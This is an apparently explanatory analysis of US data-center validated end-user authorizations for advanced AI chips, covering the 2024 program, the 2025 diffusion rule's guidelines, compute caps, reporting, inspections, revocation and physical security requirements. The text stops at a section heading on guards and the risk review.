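# Security requirements in US data-center validated end-user authorizations

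## Export licenses, validated end users and the risk of diversion

In October 2024 the US Commerce Department began to offer data-center validated end-user (VEU) authorization, which let suppliers ship advanced AI chips to an approved data center abroad without a separate export license for each order. In a January 2025 rule, the department added 19 paragraphs of conditions covering the buildings and their guards, cybersecurity, staff, ownership, customers, the training of AI models and reports to the government. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because compliance was not required until May 15, 2025, BIS never enforced any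 of the 19 paragraphs.

### How US export control reaches a foreign data center

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to list controlled items, prohibit their unauthorized export and require licenses for them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Each entry on the list has a code. For example, 3A090.a covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090.a covers the computers that contain them. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy that can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial.

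The rules still apply to goods after they leave the United States. Sending a controlled chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to someone else in the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can need a license, as the original export did. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but the EAR's foreign direct product rules put a foreign-made item under US control if certain US technology, software or factory equipment was used to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended these rules to advanced chips bound for any country, and the November 2026 repeal left that extension in place.

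The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, along with controls on supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the chip controls as aimed primarily at China, Hong Kong and Macau. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to more countries. From October 2023, advanced chips needed a license for export to three of the groups into which BIS sorts countries. Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS also required licenses worldwide for certain shipments to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed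 country or Macau, so that a Chinese cloud company could not escape the controls by building abroad.

As a result, a data center in Abu Dhabi needed a license for its chips, while one in Malaysia did not unless it had a Chinese parent company. BIS closed this gap on paper in January 2025 by requiring a license for every country. In November 2026 it closed the gap more narrowly by adding Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the three country groups subject to the license requirement.

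Individual licenses are awkward for a data center that buys large numbers of chips over several years, and the January 2025 rule made them more so. An exporter had to attach a purchase order to the application, BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on that order, and the license would generally last one year instead of the four years that is normal for other goods.

### The older program for China and India

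The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already created an alternative to individual licenses in another trade. Its *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) imposed new license requirements on about 20 kinds of product bound for military use in China, and created the validated end-user authorization as a concession to civilian customers there. China was the only eligible country at first. India became eligible in October 2007, according to BIS's *Validated End User*, a notice in the government's official gazette.

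To become a validated end user, a company that wants to receive US goods describes its ownership, its business, its ties to governments and armed forces, the items it wants and the places where it will use them. It also certifies that it will follow the rules and agrees to let US officials inspect its sites. A committee of several US agencies reviews the request. If the committee approves it, BIS adds the company to a public list in the EAR. According to BIS's explanatory page, *Validated End-User Program*, any exporter may then ship a listed item to that company immediately, without applying for a license or facing uncertainty about whether it would be granted.

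Each approval covers a named recipient, specified goods and a street address. The list that BIS reprinted in the Federal Register (2024) allowed Boeing Tianjin Composites to receive certain machine tools, provided their accuracy was no better than 13 microns, at a single address on Hebei Road in Tianjin. The entry for Samsung's memory-chip plant in Xi'an was much broader, covering nearly everything the plant needed except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chips. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also restricted all goods under the program to civil use, though by 2024 recipients in India could use them for military purposes too.

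The proposal drew 57 public comments, which ran to more than 1,000 pages and also covered other parts of the rule. Several commenters thought the certification, recordkeeping and reporting requirements were too burdensome. Others objected that a public list would reveal an exporter's best customers to its competitors, or warned that Chinese companies might not want to submit to US jurisdiction. BIS replied that participation was voluntary and that companies could continue to use individual licenses. It also said that many Chinese buyers already had several US suppliers, all of which would benefit from the buyer's approval, so it was less concerned about revealing customers. BIS estimated that exporters as a whole might save up to several million dollars a year on license applications.

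The data-center version remained voluntary. Under both the 2024 and the 2025 texts, a refused applicant faced no new license requirement and could still apply for ordinary licenses. A data center could therefore avoid the conditions by forgoing the authorization. How free that choice was depended on what ordinary licenses still offered, which the January 2025 rule changed considerably.

### The 2024 program and its two successors

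The 2024 program extended the validated end-user model used in China and India to data centers. Data centers were eligible in any country to which exports of advanced chips required a license, except countries under an arms embargo. An approved center could receive the chips and most other controlled goods it needed to operate, but could use them only at its own facilities. The rule set no general limit on computing power. Each company would receive a letter listing its permitted goods and the conditions, which officials would tailor to the risks they saw in its case. BIS expected about ten applications.

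The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 2025, usually called the diffusion rule, replaced much of this discretion with standard requirements and numerical limits. It sorted countries into three groups. The first was a list of allied countries, made up of the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered and located in these countries could receive chips without individual licenses after a one-time certification. The second group was arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which BIS would presume denial of license applications. Every other country received an allowance for licensed imports, and data centers could seek one of two kinds of approval to exceed it.

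A *universal VEU* held a single approval to build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Only companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed allied country could apply. A *national VEU* needed a separate approval for each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could seek national status, and that for both types the owner of the chips had to apply, even if another company owned the building. Both approvals came with the same 19 paragraphs, Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, called the 2025 guidelines below. By the end of January, exporters had customs codes for the two approvals, C76 and C77, according to the Census Bureau notice *New BIS License Types* (2025).

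The limits on a universal VEU were percentages of the total computing power that it and its corporate family owned. It could place no more than 25 percent outside the listed allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country not on that list. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it owned a million equal chips, for example, it could install at most 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the allied countries and at most 70,000 in any one unlisted country, such as India.

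For a national VEU, the limit was an absolute amount that rose each quarter. BIS measured it in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data center's TPP is the total for its chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large AI models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824.

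According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the final cap let a national VEU buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 "advanced GPUs", GPU being the common name for this type of chip. Dividing the rule's final figure of 5,064,000,000 TPP by 320,000 gives 15,825 TPP per chip, so the unnamed GPU was effectively an H100. Dividing every other figure in the schedule by 15,825 also gives a round number of chips, which suggests that officials set the caps in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

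| Period | Cap per company, per country (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
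| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These are totals for the installed stock, so the second quarter's 60,000 includes the first quarter's 40,000. The allowance is measured in computing power, so a chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would count as two H100s. Chips that a company lost, broke, moved or resold dropped out of the count. That is reasonable for failed chips, but it would also have let an operator replace missing ones, so the count's accuracy depended on the loss reports that the guidelines required.

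Companies without VEU status faced much tighter limits. All licensed imports into a country outside the allied list shared one allowance of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, just under 50,000 H100s, after which BIS would deny applications. A government could have the allowance doubled by giving the United States suitable assurances. Small buyers could avoid the limit, since a company could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. But a single national VEU could eventually install more than six times what the whole country could import under ordinary licenses, and its chips did not count against the country's allowance. In 2007 BIS could reasonably tell critics to keep using individual licenses, but by 2025 that option would have been much less useful to a large data-center company in the Gulf or India.

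### What can go wrong at an approved data center

*Diversion* is the movement of controlled chips, or of the computing power they supply, to a party or use that the export rules bar. Diversion of a machine tool mostly means that the tool ends up in the wrong factory, but a data center can also supply computing power to a barred party or use while its chips stay in place.

The most obvious form of diversion is resale or theft of the chips. A recipient might order more than it needs and sell the rest to a Chinese buyer, or a thief might take servers from a truck or a warehouse. Some of the rule's supporters worried most about this danger. The AI developer Anthropic, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), called the framework essential to "curbing the illicit smuggling of advanced semiconductors".

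Through remote access, a customer in an arms-embargoed country can rent computing power from a data center elsewhere while the chips stay in place, so an inspector who counts the chips will not detect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered this risk in 2024. One possible VEU condition it gave as an example was a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. It issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing customers from circumventing existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

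A data center may also hold AI models whose *weights*, the numbers learned in training, are more valuable than its chips. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. An intruder or a dishonest employee could take them even if every chip stayed in place and every customer was legitimate. This is not diversion in the sense above, because neither hardware nor computing service moves. The diffusion rule therefore created a separate license requirement for the weights of the most advanced models, in entry 4E091 of the control list. Perkins Coie gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations in training. Published weights were exempt.

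Finally, the approved recipient may itself do harm with the chips. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced models could support military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The EAR's general limits on end use already prohibited some of these uses, and supplying chips for them counts as diversion. But an approved company could, for example, use its own chips to help its own government censor the press without anything reaching a barred party. The 2024 text reflects this distinction, since it included the question of whether an applicant could guard against "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources".

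### Three classes of condition

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, described the result as a system that governed who could import chips and how many, as well as where companies could deploy them and how they had to secure them. BIS grouped the 19 paragraphs under headings such as "Export Restrictions", "Acceptable Use Policies" and "Security Requirements". Sorting the paragraphs by what each one regulates is more useful for seeing which of them prevented diversion.

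*Diversion conditions* govern where chips and computing power go. Under paragraph 4, the clearest case, a VEU needed permission from BIS to transfer advanced chips to any entity located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

*Operating conditions* govern how the company runs the facility, whoever its customers are. Paragraph 14, for instance, banned windows in server areas.

*Conduct conditions* govern what people develop or do with AI on the chips. Under paragraph 9, the VEU had to ensure that nobody used the chips for activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including censorship and unlawful surveillance.

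The classes do not match the four risks one to one. A server room without windows is harder to break into, which gives some protection against the theft of chips and perhaps of weights. The requirement is still an operating condition, because an operator could violate it for years without any chips or computing time reaching a barred party. The classes also differ in what they cost an honest company. A ban on sales to Chinese buyers costs it little beyond the expense of checking its customers, because it never meant to make those sales, but it would still have to pay for the windowless room.

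## How a data center was approved, inspected and removed

King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway to Export* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, lists the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam among the countries eligible for data-center VEU status. A company in Abu Dhabi that wanted this status in the autumn of 2024 could apply itself or let one of its suppliers apply. The applicant submitted a request for an advisory opinion, a procedure that companies otherwise use to ask BIS how the export rules apply to a planned transaction.

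### The 2024 application

Supplement No. 8 to Part 748 of the EAR set out what the application had to contain. Part A contained the general questions and certification that the older VEUs in China and India also had to complete. Part B, which BIS added in 2024, applied only to data centers. Its ten items, as printed in the Federal Register, were:

1. the controlled goods that the data center needed, and why;
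2. business or corporate ties to governments and armed forces;
3. ties to organizations on the Entity List (foreign parties to which exports need a license that BIS often refuses) or on a separate list of military end users;
4. physical security at each site, and "logical" security, meaning control over who can log in to the machines;
5. policies on which employees could enter the data center or log in;
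6. current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or similar obstacle kept the company from naming them;
7. an information security plan;
8. the design of the network, and the service providers;
9. a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the supply chain;
10. export-control training and compliance procedures.

The information security plan had six parts: cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, technology control, personnel security, incident handling and, for cloud companies, tenant setup and identification. The technology control plan was probably the most useful for detecting diversion, because it had to describe how much computing power each intended use required. If the Abu Dhabi company asked for 20,000 chips and its customers' work needed 5,000, reviewers could ask what the other 15,000 were for. Officials could also check the customer list against their own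 lists of barred parties before any chips left the factory.

In most of part B, BIS asked applicants for descriptions but set no standard. Under item 4, for example, it suggested round-the-clock and third-party monitoring but required neither. Applicants could propose their own arrangements, and officials would decide whether those were good enough.

BIS described some of these requirements differently in the preamble, the explanatory text that precedes the binding amendments. There it asked for a cybersecurity plan that included compliance with relevant standards from NIST, the US government's standards institute, while the regulation required only a "cybersecurity plan". In the preamble, BIS also asked applicants to keep out "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors" without specifying either. The regulation named all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. That was clearer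 but much broader, because read literally it would exclude a Chinese-made cooling fan. It was narrower in one respect, since it did not cover a banned supplier from Russia.

A third difference was that BIS asked in the preamble about ties to parties on several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists, while the regulation named only the two lists in item 3. A careful applicant would have answered both versions. BIS could request more information at any time, and completing the form did not entitle an applicant to approval.

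BIS expected ten applications and estimated their paperwork under the system for ordinary licenses, at 29.4 minutes each, or about five hours in total. Half an hour is almost certainly too little time for a company to write a network description, a supply-chain plan and six security plans. The law firm King & Spalding told clients to expect "significant hurdles".

### The committee, the host government and the letter

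The End-User Review Committee decided whether to approve the application. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, Commerce chairs the committee, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, as appropriate, other agencies. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company or add goods to an existing approval, but it can remove a company by majority vote. The August 2026 text of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* has the same voting rules.

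If only the four named departments voted, any one of them could block an approval and three could revoke one, which made removal easier than approval. A Defense Department official who distrusted the Abu Dhabi company's military contacts could have blocked its approval without persuading anyone else.

The committee considered the company's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its plans for the technology and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. It also considered the host country's export controls and whether its government supported the international agreements that coordinate such controls. The committee could require officials to visit the site before it voted.

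The preamble also described a more direct role for the host government. BIS wrote that the applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely, but the regulation did not contain this requirement. Law firms' advice to clients reflected the difference. King & Spalding wrote that the host country must provide assurances, while Paul, Weiss took its list of review factors from the regulation and did not mention assurances.

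Such assurances had a plausible purpose, because a company that promises to keep its chips and admit inspectors cannot stop its own government from seizing the chips or refusing the inspectors visas. But a well-run company could wait indefinitely for a diplomatic agreement it had little influence over.

If the committee approved the application, BIS set out any conditions in the approval letter. It gave five examples in the preamble:

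- put physical and logical security measures in place;
- deny access to people working for entities or countries of concern;
- deny access to people working for a party on the Entity List;
- allow visits by US officials;
- do not supply computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

The threshold on computing power is a diversion condition, and so are the two bans on access where they apply to customers. The security measures are operating conditions, and the visits are for checking compliance with the other four. None of the five is a conduct condition, although the EAR's general bans on certain end uses still applied to every VEU. The public list of VEUs showed each company, its goods and its addresses but not its conditions, so a competitor could not learn from it what BIS had required of an approved company.

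BIS treated everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. The company had to report any material change promptly, both while the committee was considering the request and after approval. For example, the Abu Dhabi company might have had to tell BIS if it took on a new shareholder or replaced its security contractor.

### What the 2025 rule changed

Under the diffusion rule of January 2025, an applicant for universal or national VEU status had to certify that it would follow the 2025 guidelines, so it could read most of the requirements before deciding whether to apply. BIS could still add requirements for a national VEU, depending on the location and the risks there, but it could not add any for a universal VEU when it granted the original application.

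The Abu Dhabi company could seek only national status, because the United Arab Emirates was not on the list of allied countries. It would have faced the fixed guidelines and possibly further conditions. A US cloud company building nearby as a universal VEU would have known all its requirements in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security also aimed to decide complete universal VEU applications within 30 days of filing, a target it did not offer national applicants.

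BIS also changed part B of Supplement No. 8. Only national applicants still had to list their customers. Applicants now had to describe ties only to the governments and armies of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, rather than to those of every country. The ban on Chinese equipment now covered only certain chips, networking products and other listed equipment and services.

Under one new item, which applied only to national applicants, they had to describe how they would verify that their chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested using "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping time is how long a signal takes to reach another computer and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometers away. Because the method locates only the machine that answers, an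 operator accounting for thousands of chips would need to test each server and have some way to prove which server was answering.

The 2025 rule also began requiring VEU status for both the owner of the chips and any separate company that ran them. If other companies controlled part of the facility, a universal applicant had to supply signed certifications from them, and a national applicant had to supply written assurances. Without these requirements, an owner could have promised security measures that only its landlord could carry out.

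#### Government arrangements

Paragraph 12 of the guidelines made national VEUs eligible only if there was a "government-to-government arrangement" between their government and the United States. This appears to turn the 2024 assurances into a binding requirement. But in the same rule, BIS wrote in § 748.15, the main VEU regulation, that assurances from the host government "may be sought" before it granted national status, which seemed to leave the decision to BIS. BIS did not explain how to reconcile the two provisions.

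Universal VEUs did not need such an arrangement to obtain their status. But under paragraph 12, if either government withdrew from one, BIS could revoke the status of the national VEUs the arrangement covered and, "as appropriate", a universal VEU's ability to operate in that country. An operator could therefore lose its authorization without having broken any rule.

#### Notice of new sites and transfers

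A universal VEU could expand to new countries without a new application, so BIS required 180 days' notice before any shipments to a new data center. Under paragraph 5, the company also had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under its authorization, and give 60 days' notice of planned data centers in countries it had not mentioned before. A company entering a new country would have had to meet both requirements, and the 180-day period would usually have determined its schedule.

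Paragraph 5 addressed diversion by requiring the company to give notice, which gave officials two months to object before chips moved to a country where they might be harder to trace. BIS could require a license or add conditions for entry into the country, but if it did nothing, the company could go ahead.

### Reports and records

Both rules required reports from the data center twice a year. In 2024, BIS required the company to report what items it had received and how it was using them. In 2025, BIS kept the inventory report, dropped most of the questions about use, and added a separate chip count under paragraph 10 of the guidelines.

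| Information reported | 2024 program | 2025 universal VEU | 2025 national VEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of goods received | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of receipt | Yes, and who received them | Yes | Yes |
| How the company used its computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Customers | Names and a description of their use | No | Names only |
| Chip count by facility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips lost, broken, moved or resold | No | Yes | Yes |
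| Due dates | January 15 and July 15 | January 15 and July 15 (inventory); February 1 and August 1 (chip count) | Same as universal |

The company had to count chips across its whole corporate family, including parents and subsidiaries. For each type of advanced chip, it had to report the quantities purchased, approved for export, reexported, transferred and installed. It also had to report its total computing power, including chips not yet installed, and account for losses.

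Comparing these figures was a sensible way to look for missing hardware. Suppose a company reported buying 30,000 chips, installing 24,000, storing 4,000 and losing 500 to failures. BIS could ask what had happened to the other 1,500. But the company supplied the figures itself, so if it had sold those chips, it could record them as broken. Paragraph 10 required quantities and types but not serial numbers, which would have made such false entries easier to detect.

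The paragraph also seems to contain a drafting error. It required companies to report chips installed everywhere except Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and "countries not listed" among the allies. Read literally, this exempted the Abu Dhabi company from counting the chips in its own data center but required a count from a center in Germany. BIS probably meant "countries listed", since it worried more about diversion from countries outside the allied group. The total of computing power in the next sentence did include those countries, so it might still have revealed a missing shipment.

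The reports required under the 2025 rule were less useful for detecting remote access than those required in 2024. A chip count cannot show that a Chinese company is renting part of a data center through an intermediary. A 2024 report might have shown this, because it had to describe each customer's use. After January 2025, a national VEU had to give only its customers' names, and a universal VEU did not have to give even those. This mattered because universal status was open to the large US cloud companies, which have many more customers than a typical national applicant. But a list of every customer of a global cloud service would have been enormous and commercially sensitive, and BIS may have doubted that it could use one.

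Paragraph 11 made up for part of this loss by requiring a VEU to monitor its own compliance with all the conditions, carry out due diligence on end users and notify BIS if it ever failed to meet a condition. The VEU also had to keep records for five years and hand them over on request, so BIS could still have obtained a universal VEU's customer records, but it would have needed a reason to ask for them.

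Suppliers provided a second set of records under both rules. Before the first shipment, a supplier had to obtain the VEU's certification that it would follow the rules. The supplier also had to tell the VEU in writing what each shipment contained and which controls applied. A company that reexported chips from a third country had to report the quantity and value twice a year. If a distributor in Singapore reported sending 10,000 chips to Abu Dhabi and the data center's inventory listed 9,600, comparing the two records would reveal the difference without a visit to either site.

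BIS never enforced the chip counts, the first of which would have been due on August 1, 2025. Under the 2024 program, a center approved that year did not have to report until January 15, 2025, at the earliest, the day the diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register.

### On-site reviews

Every VEU agreed to inspections when it applied. Under the 2024 rule, US officials could visit before approval, and afterward they could check whether the company was meeting the conditions in its letter. Section 748.15 also required companies to allow reviews of their records, including on site. Paragraph 11 of the 2025 guidelines added that VEUs must cooperate with BIS audits of "records and facilities".

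Different risks would have required different kinds of inspection. An official could look for missing chips by counting servers and comparing the count with the reports, but would need access to the building and some assurance that the operator had not borrowed chips from another site for the day. To find a barred remote customer, the official would need account records, usage logs and enough technical skill to interpret them. A tour would be enough to check most of the guards and locks, but would reveal little about who was renting the machines.

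These rights allowed inspections but did not require them. Both versions of Section 748.15 provided for "periodic" review of records, but neither they nor the 2025 guidelines set a minimum number of site visits or charged VEUs a fee that could pay for inspectors. BIS relied instead on reports from the companies, its own requests for records and, for cybersecurity, annual attestations from accredited outside assessors.

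The more sites BIS had to oversee, the less it could have done beyond paper checks. With about ten applicants, as BIS expected in 2024, officials might have visited each one fairly often. But a universal VEU could open data centers in many countries under one approval, with no new committee vote for each site, so the workload could have grown much faster than the number of approved companies. Fewer visits would also have made the operators' reports less useful, since an operator willing to sell chips illegally would presumably be willing to file a false count.

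### Revocation

The main penalty for breaking the conditions was loss of VEU status. Under the 2024 rule, the government could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an authorization. Under paragraph 19 of the 2025 guidelines, the government could also revoke status in one country or worldwide, deny the company chip allocations or export licenses, and impose other penalties available under US law.

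The denial of licenses also mattered, because a company that lost only its VEU status could go back to individual licenses. Even if BIS granted them, a former national VEU would have had to share its country's much smaller allowance with other buyers.

BIS had used its power to withdraw VEU privileges well before the data-center program, and it could act against a single facility without expelling the whole company. After approving several GE India sites in July 2009, BIS suspended shipments to one of them, GE Fanuc Systems, until further notice, and in the same rule suspended shipments to another VEU, Aviza. GE India kept its status elsewhere, and the October 2024 list still included two of its sites in Bangalore.

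The largest recent test came in 2025 and involved chip factories in China, not data centers. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, BIS let Samsung and SK hynix, South Korean memory-chip makers, continue to supply their plants there. In 2023, it made this permission longer-term by expanding the companies' VEU listings. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS said in 2023 it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruptions to supply chains, but two years later was calling the program a loophole.

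The committee removed Samsung's Xi'an plant, SK hynix's Wuxi plant and Intel's former plant in Dalian. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* notes that SK hynix had bought the Dalian plant earlier in 2025, so all three were Korean-owned by then. BIS announced the decision on August 29 and made it effective on December 31. The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips* reported that the companies would then need licenses to buy US equipment for China. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected that the United States had "turned export controls into a tool".

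BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) states only that the committee had decided to remove the plants. It does not allege that any of them had broken a condition. The revocation is good evidence that the government could withdraw even a valuable authorization, held by a major company from an allied country, on four months' notice. It is much weaker evidence that BIS could detect and punish a violation, because BIS did not claim to have found one.

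The threat of revocation works best if an operator expects to keep its status as long as it complies. If a change of policy can end the authorization anyway, the operator gains less by complying and has more reason to import as many chips as it can while the approval lasts. A data center would still have had strong reasons to comply, since a violation could bring fines, criminal charges or the loss of ordinary licenses, none of which follow from a change of policy alone.

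Revocation also meant more work for the government. BIS estimated that removing the three plants would lead to 1,000 more license applications a year, one hundred times the number of applications it had expected for the entire 2024 data-center program. Officials would have to review each one, which would take up time the VEU program was supposed to save. A large data-center company that lost its status but remained eligible for licenses would have added to their work in the same way.

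Revocation stops new shipments under the authorization but does not remove chips already in the building, so the effect on the operator would have depended on how many more chips it needed. A company halfway through construction would have suffered badly, while one that had just filled its halls could have run them for years. TheTPU or GPU chips already delivered would still have been subject to the EAR, so the operator could not legally have sent them to China without a license. Section 748.15 released a VEU from conditions on goods that no longer needed a license, but it did not address goods delivered before a revocation. BIS therefore left open whether an operator that had lost its status would still have had to count its chips, admit inspectors or keep its guards on patrol.

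## Physical security and custody of the chips

Paragraph 16 of the 2025 guidelines covered the chips' shipment to the data center, paragraph 14 covered their protection once installed, and paragraph 17 covered their disposal. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with paragraphs 16 and 17 but 365 days for paragraph 14. From May 15, 2025, to January 15, 2026, a new VEU would therefore have had to track its chips in transit, but paragraph 14 would not yet have required any guards or alarms at the data center.

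The measures addressed several threats, only some of which were diversion.

| Measure | Main threat | Is the threat diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment plan and chain of custody (16) | Theft or loss on the way | Yes, if the chips reach a barred party |
| Measures against tampering (16 and 14(d)) | Altered hardware, including devices that spy on the computation | Not in itself, though an alteration could hide where a chip is |
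| Procedures against seizure (14(c)) | The host government taking the chips | Yes, because the government would have no authorization to hold them |
| Risk review (14(e)) | Any of the threats listed here | In part |
| No windows in server areas (14(f)) | Break-ins and spying from outside | Only the theft of chips |
| Doors, alarms and guards (14(f)) | Burglary and sabotage | Only the theft of chips |
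| Sanitization (17) | Data left on old equipment | No |
| Disposal (17) | Old chips returning to use with a barred party | Yes |

### Transit

Suppose the Abu Dhabi company ordered 20,000 chips. A factory in Taiwan would probably make them, a server company would build them into 2,500 machines with eight chips each, and a freight company would fly the machines to the Gulf. At each handover, someone could steal a pallet or send it elsewhere with false papers.

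Under paragraph 16, the company and its chip provider had to write and maintain a shipment security plan. BIS required the plan to include:

- "validated" shipping providers;
- a positive chain of custody, meaning a record of who held the goods at every stage;
- measures against theft and tampering;
- an inspection and inventory on arrival;
- a report to BIS of any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.

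The inventory was probably the most useful of these for catching diversion, because the company would learn on delivery if any of the 2,500 servers were missing and would have to report it.

BIS did not define a validated shipping provider. The freight industry already certifies carriers of valuable goods, for example under the trucking standards of the Transported Asset Protection Association, but BIS did not say whether such a certificate was enough. BIS also made the VEU responsible for the chips in transit, even if the seller had hired the carrier. A careful buyer would therefore have written a say in the choice of carrier into the purchase contract.

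Thirty days is a long time to report a theft, since a thief could fly the chips from the Gulf to Hong Kong in a day. A company needs some time to find out whether a missing pallet was stolen or is in the wrong warehouse, but BIS could have asked for a quick first notice and a full report later. It did ask VEUs to report "any anomalies" in transit, but set no separate deadline.

It is also unclear whether the 30-day limit applied to chips stolen after installation, since it appears in a sentence about shipments. If it did not, the company might have been able to wait until the next chip count on August 1 to report a February 2 burglary. Paragraph 11 required notice whenever a VEU failed to meet a condition, but a company could meet every condition and still be burgled.

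### The building

BIS said the 2024 program was partly meant to ensure high standards of physical security, but it let applicants propose their own measures. In 2025 it set specific requirements. Paragraph 14(f) cited three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) 4-010-05, a US Defense Department standard for rooms that hold especially sensitive classified information. According to training slides from NAVFAC (2024), the US Navy's construction command, one of the two kinds of room the standard covers is typically found in command headquarters, operation centers and communication centers.

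BIS did not say which edition of the standard it meant. The Navy's slides, from three months before the rule, list the edition of May 2023. In that edition, published online by WBDG (2023), a library of building standards, the three sections cover the following:

- *Section 3-4.4.1, variations in perimeter walls.* The intelligence agencies' wall drawings are only suggestions. Builders may use other techniques that meet the security standards, and a wall that is thicker for structural reasons should not need a waiver.
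- *Section 3-4.6.10, emergency exits.* These doors must have no hardware on the outside, a deadbolt approved by the US General Services Administration and an alarm that is on at all times. They must also meet the rules for other perimeter doors, which have to be solid, without glass panels.
- *Section 3-4.17.3, intrusion detection.* When the room is unoccupied, sensors must protect the perimeter doors and any other opening large enough for a person. Motion sensors must cover the places where valuable assets are stored or the paths that lead to them.

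The section on walls that BIS cited contains almost no requirements of its own. The important rule is in section 3-4.4, which BIS did not cite. It requires walls to run from the true floor to the true ceiling so that nobody can climb over them above a false ceiling. On a broader reading, the citation also covered the wall standards that section 3-4.4.1 discusses, which are largely about sound. Under those standards, loud speech inside the room must be faint and unintelligible from outside. That makes sense for a room where officers discuss intelligence but has little value for a server hall. BIS may have meant to cite the whole of section 3-4.4, or may have used an edition with different numbering.

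A commercial builder could have met the door requirements fairly easily, apart from obtaining the American deadbolt. The soundproofing rules for doors do not apply if the room is a declared "non-discussion area" with an alarm, an arrangement that would suit a server hall.

The alarm section would have been much harder to comply with abroad, because it was written for US military buildings. The system must meet UL 2050, a private standard whose text is available only to organizations with a relevant role in US national industrial security. Only cleared personnel may change the alarm settings, and a government accrediting official must approve the plans before installation. The Abu Dhabi company would have had no such official and probably no staff with US clearances. BIS would have had to waive or replace these requirements, and the guidelines contained no instructions for doing so.

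#### Windows and leaking signals

BIS was stricter about windows than the military standard. Paragraph 14 banned them in "server core areas". WBDG's edition of the standard calls for few windows but allows them if they do not open and if they block sight and sound. Windows less than 18 feet above the ground also need alarms. The ban would have cost most new data centers little, because server halls seldom have windows, but a company converting an office building might have had to brick some up.

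BIS left out the standard's section on electronic emanations, the faint signals that running equipment gives off, which an eavesdropper may be able to turn back into data. Shielding a large server hall would be expensive, and a model thief would probably try the network first. But without that section, the building requirements offered only modest protection against spying on the computation.

#### Guards and the risk review

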